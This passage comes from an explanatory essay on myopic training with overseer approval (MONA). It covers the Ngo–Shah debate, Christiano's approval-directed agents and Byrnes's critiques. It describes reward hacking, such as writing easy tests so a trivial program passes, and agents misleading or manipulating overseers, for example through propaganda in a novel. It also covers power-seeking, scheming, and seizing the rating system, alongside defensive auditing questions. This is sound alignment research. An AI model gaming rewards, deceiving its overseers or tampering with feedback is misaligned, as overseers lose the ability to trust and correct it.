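| 4. Finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and passes on the reward | Hacks that the overseer completes without noticing |
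| 5. Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| 6. Lets the agent finish for real and repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning | Everything that an ordinary agent can exploit |

They expect the second method to be right in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. The first method is more restrictive because the overseer has to be able to complete the whole plan. The second only requires the overseer to see why a step is useful, which is usually easier than planning and carrying out the rest.

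Suppose a competent programmer oversees the test-writing task. Under the first method, the programmer imagines using the tests to find bugs. Ten tests that all use isosceles triangles would find few, so the programmer gives them low approval. The second method gives a similar result if the programmer predicts progress towards a working program.

A prediction market could reverse this, as it did for the parcel robot. Its traders would be paid according to the measured score, so they would forecast a score of 1 after easy tests.

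Under the fourth method, the programmer writes a working program that passes either kind of test, so the approval is about equal and the agent has no reason to prefer thorough tests. If it happens to write easy ones, the length penalty makes a one-line program the best choice on the next step. Under the fifth and sixth methods, the agent's own programs determine the approval, which is 0.6 after thorough tests and 1 after easy ones.

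In this example, the third method is more dangerous than the fourth, even though the market never sees the result of the action. The order can change because the listed methods differ in whether anyone observes the result, who finishes the task, and what the predictor is meant to predict. Whether a method prevents a hack depends mainly on whether approval rises *because* the hack will earn a high measured reward. A market or a critic can pass on that information in advance.

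The experiments cover only a small part of the list. In the loan task, the hack came back when approval was based on a frozen model's decisions, which resembles the fourth method. Heath reads the list as a conjecture that safety falls steadily as approval depends more on outcomes. Heath's software offers five kinds of approval for testing this, from exact forecasts to learned classifiers, but Heath leaves the fourth and fifth methods for future work.

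Heath's classifiers also show that learning from past episodes need not reward hacks. Their training data included a label for each episode, marking the behaviour as intended or hacked, as well as its score. But someone has to recognize the hacks to label them, and MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognize them.

### Turning approval into a full-horizon reward

MONA's use of approval comes from Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for *approval-directed agents*, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. According to Steven Byrnes's essay *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Holden Karnofsky later described a similar idea under the name "process-based supervision", citing Ought and crediting mainly Christiano.

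Christiano's definition covers how the agent chooses, not the horizon over which it is trained. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training isn't needed to produce the same choices, because any approval can be converted into a reward for full-horizon training.

Let M(s,a) be everything that reinforces an action under MONA, meaning the base reward for the step plus the approval. Let m(s) be the highest M available in state s, and set it to zero after the episode ends. The converted reward is

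$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')=M(s,a)-\gamma m(s')$$

Ngo obtains this by putting M in the place of Q\* in the Bellman equation and solving for the reward. Adding up the rewards over an episode of n steps shows why it works:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\left[M(s_t,a_t)-\gamma m(s_{t+1})\right]=m(s_0)-\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\left[m(s_t)-M(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The agent can't change m(s₀), because it is already in s₀. Each bracket on the right is the best available rating minus the rating of the action the agent took. This difference is never negative, so the agent maximizes its return by choosing a top-rated action at every step. A full-horizon agent trained on R therefore has the same optimal choices as a one-step agent trained on M.

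In the test-writing example, M is 1.0 for thorough tests and 0.1 for easy ones. On the second step, the best program earns 0.6 or 1.

| Step | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tests | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 |
| Writing the program | 0.6 | 1 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The totals equal the original ratings, so the agent writes thorough tests even though it optimizes the whole episode. A short horizon is not the only way to make the overseer's judgement determine the value of an action.

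The conversion is more fragile, though. In the table, the designer cancelled the hack's payoff by subtracting exactly 1 after easy tests. If the designer didn't know that any program could do well on those tests and subtracted 0, easy tests would total 1.1 and the hack would win. In general, if the designer's estimate of m is m̂, the agent's return gains

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}\gamma^t\left[m(s_t)-\hat m(s_t)\right]$$

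The agent then benefits from reaching states where it can earn more than the designer expected, for instance because the overseer is easy to mislead there. Myopic training avoids this problem because it doesn't use the estimate. Ngo accepts that the maximum is hard to compute when there are too many actions to check, as when a language model writes free text, but expects that designers could usually find a nearly equivalent reward.

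Shah accepted the equivalence and said that the converted reward would not encourage catastrophic behaviour either. He objected that the overseer has already worked out which actions deserve credit, and that the conversion spreads this information over later rewards, so the agent has to work it out again. Ngo had conceded the same about the simple conversion, and saw an advantage only if the overseer also used later rewards to correct its earlier ratings. For example, an overseer could then judge a speech by the audience's reaction. But these corrections also make the training signal depend on outcomes again.

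Other participants in the discussion doubted that the equivalence proves much, because any policy is optimal for some reward. For example, the reward could be 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for every other action. The practical question is which rewards and ratings people would actually give.

### Small mistakes by the overseer

Shah's main argument for myopic training is that small mistakes in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small mistakes in approval probably won't. An agent rewarded for every berry it collects over a long period can collect more by gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. An overseer who rates actions would object if the agent tried to take over a farm. Christiano had made a similar case in 2014. He expected that an approval-directed agent with a careless overseer would do sloppy work, while an agent with slightly wrong goals would have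 a reason to hide the problem.

Ngo replied that an overseer who approves of actions because they lead to more berries will also approve of gathering resources. An overseer who notices a dangerous step could just as well penalize it through an ordinary reward. Shah agreed that this was possible, but thought people were better at judging actions than at writing rewards.

Worst-case error bounds don't favour approval over reward. If a reward is wrong by at most ε per step, it misstates any policy's return by at most ε/(1 − γ), so an agent that optimizes it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If approval is within ε of Q\*, a one-step agent's loss has the same bound. But with γ = 0.99 and step rewards between 0 and 1, values can reach 100, so an error of 1% of the scale is 0.01 for a reward and 1 for approval. Shah's claim therefore depends on what kinds of mistakes people make, which these bounds don't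 cover.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which a reward slightly confuses what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. An agent that optimizes this reward does very badly on the true reward. Approval mixes means and ends on purpose, because the overseer rates a step by what it is good for. When an agent optimizes over a full horizon, rewarding means at every step can keep it from ever achieving the end they serve, as with the agent that endlessly tidied its tests. This supports the first half of Shah's argument, but it doesn't show that mistakes in approval are harmless when they count only once.

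A supporter of Shah's view added that a dangerous plan would need many independent approvals. Ngo answered that the approvals aren't independent if the same misunderstanding lies behind all of them. He proposed measuring an error by the size of the flaw in the overseer's reasoning, because one small flaw can affect many ratings. In the parcel robot example, a single overrated state was enough for a one-step agent to complete the hack.

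Christiano gives an example of how the rating scale alone can cause a disaster. An agent has to decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It believes the overseer knows whether the bridge is safe. If the overseer always rates the best option 1 and everything else 0, the agent expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying, so it crosses. To prevent this, the overseer's ratings have to reflect how bad a collapse would be.

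### Judging an action after seeing the results

Myopic training doesn't by itself prevent the overseer from waiting to see results before rating actions. Shah suggested in 2020 that an overseer could watch a whole episode and then rate each action separately. This would avoid many mistakes, because the overseer would no longer have to guess what an action would lead to.

Ngo objected that it would also bring back the incentive to manipulate the overseer. If a series of actions leads the overseer to believe that the final state is wonderful, an overseer who looks back from that state will approve of every action in the series. The overseer then passes reward back to earlier actions, even though the training algorithm does not. Ngo called this arrangement "semi-myopia" and thought it might still be a useful compromise.

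By 2025, the MONA paper, which Shah co-wrote, had adopted the stricter rule against basing approval on observed consequences. This rule can make single-step hacks harder to catch, because seeing the outcome may expose a bad answer that looked good at first. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Liang and others to show overseers simulated outcomes, so that they don't reward an assistant for telling people what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to deal with such hacks in other ways, because they expect feedback based on hindsight to make multi-step hacks possible again.

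Ngo also doubted that keeping the results from the overseer would be enough. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. A very detailed prediction would include the propaganda, which might then persuade the overseer. Ngo argued that a prediction too vague to persuade the overseer would also be too vague to guide other long projects, such as building a rocket, where an early choice of bolts depends on details many months ahead.

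This challenges the assumption that a prediction is safe just because it comes first. But some useful judgements need little detail. A programmer doesn't need to predict the program to see that ten nearly identical tests are inadequate. The experiments so far don't show whether the same is true of long engineering projects.

### Short-sighted training and long-term plans

Ngo and Shah agreed that myopic training probably doesn't produce an agent that thinks only about the present. Suppose one agent trains on reward over the full horizon, and another trains one step at a time on approval equal to Q\*. Both have to predict which actions have the highest Q\*, and thinking many steps ahead helps them do that, even though later rewards don't count in the second agent's training.

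An agent that can plan might also use this ability for goals that training never intended. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that reasons about its own situation and, in a single step, commits its later selves to a plan. Their training method gives the agent no incentive to do this, but they consider the concern reasonable and credit it largely to Ngo. They add that giving a model a stable character might lead it to pursue hacks that the reward doesn't encourage.

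Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, raises a similar worry about AI systems that learn the way he thinks human brains do. In the comments, Shah pointed out that even ordinary training rewards only what happens within some limited time, so secret attempts to gain power should be attractive only if they bring reward within that time. Byrnes replied that people's plans aren't limited to the period for which they have been rewarded, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan.

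These arguments show that there are limits to what the short horizon can achieve. It determines which behaviour training reinforces, but the agent's goals and how far ahead it plans also depend on what it learned before and how it generalizes.

Christiano had also considered that an agent might pursue goals internally in order to predict its overseer's ratings. He suggested that the overseer's approval could guide the agent's internal decisions as well, such as which calculation to perform next. The MONA experiments don't test this idea because their ratings covered only the agent's outputs.

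### Good plans that the overseer can't foresee

An overseer that rejects every plan it doesn't understand will also reject some excellent ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because its benefits surprised people. In Go, giving up such moves would bring no safety benefit, since the rules define winning exactly. When the reward may be wrong, however, people can't easily tell whether a surprising move that earns high reward is brilliant or a hack.

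Ngo considers this a severe drawback. AlphaGo's developers needed only a simple program to recognize a win, and he estimates that having to understand the value of every move first would have delayed the project by years or decades. Shah replied that someone always has to predict long-term effects, because nobody can wait a hundred years to rate one action. He would rather have the overseer make these predictions than an agent whose judgement nobody can yet trust. The overseer could also be more capable than a single person, for example a team of people and AI models that debate each action.

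Byrnes is more pessimistic. He argues in his essay on process-based supervision that the method would carry a "very big alignment tax", meaning a large loss of ability in return for safety. This is his main reason for rejecting MONA in the 2025 post. But he also describes the usual training of chatbots on human preferences as similar to MONA, and thinks this limits long-term power-seeking. He sees some of the same protection in training on tasks with checkable answers, though he thinks developers may give it up to get more capable models. Training a coding agent on the final result of a hundred-turn episode already gives up some of that protection.

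The experiments give only weak evidence about the size of the loss. A reader of the blog post asked whether the overseer could do just as well by choosing the actions itself. The reply was that the MONA agents' true scores rose during training, which suggests they found better actions than the untrained model would have chosen. But the monitor's ratings in the loan task hardly varied, and the prompt in the test-writing task made the agent start out worse than its overseer. Neither case shows an agent carrying out a long plan that its overseer could recognize but not devise.

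### Questions to ask about a proposed setup

Readers can use three questions to check a claim that a training method is safe because it is myopic or because an overseer approves each step.

To check whether later rewards affect an early action's update, an engineer can record an episode, change one reward near the end, and recalculate the number that multiplies the gradient for that action. If the number changes, the later reward affects the update. The test should run over several rounds of training, with the critic and any learned overseer updated on the changed data, because a critic passes on later rewards only after it has learned from them. Comparing the multipliers is better than comparing the resulting policies, because an update for one action also changes a neural network's behaviour elsewhere.

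Full-horizon training on a converted reward fails this test even when the conversion is exact, because the later rewards are still present and only cancel out. The designer has to show that they cancel in every state the agent can reach, including those no one expected.

**Did anyone fit the forecast to outcomes?** This is easy to overlook when a market pays traders according to the measured score, or when a developer trains a step-by-step grader on which solutions eventually passed. Farquhar and colleagues rule out ratings like that grader's, which work backwards from results. Human overseers can also start fitting their forecasts to outcomes if they watch a dashboard of scores and notice that easy tests tend to lead to high ones. One check is to ask whether the forecast for the hack's first step would fall, after the next round of fitting, if the hack stopped raising the measured score.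 If it would, the forecast has been rewarding the hack.

A forecast fitted to outcomes can improve without favouring hacks if the labels record whether people got what they wanted. The designer then depends on whoever assigns the labels to notice when an episode only looks successful.

**Can one step do the harm?** Even with a short horizon and an overseer who never sees results, an agent can do damage in a single action, such as deleting a database or emailing thousands of people. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps well below the size at which one action could have an unacceptable effect. They warn that this may severely restrict very capable systems, and that nobody knows where the limit would be.

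The agent may also be able to tamper with an action's rating just by taking that action. An earlier proposal, *decoupled approval*, addresses this by asking the overseer about a different action from the one the agent takes, so that the agent can't raise an action's score by using that action to interfere with the feedback. This works only if the interference doesn't also favour the action under review. If a step gives the agent lasting control over the system that records the ratings, no later rating can be trusted, even if the horizon is short.
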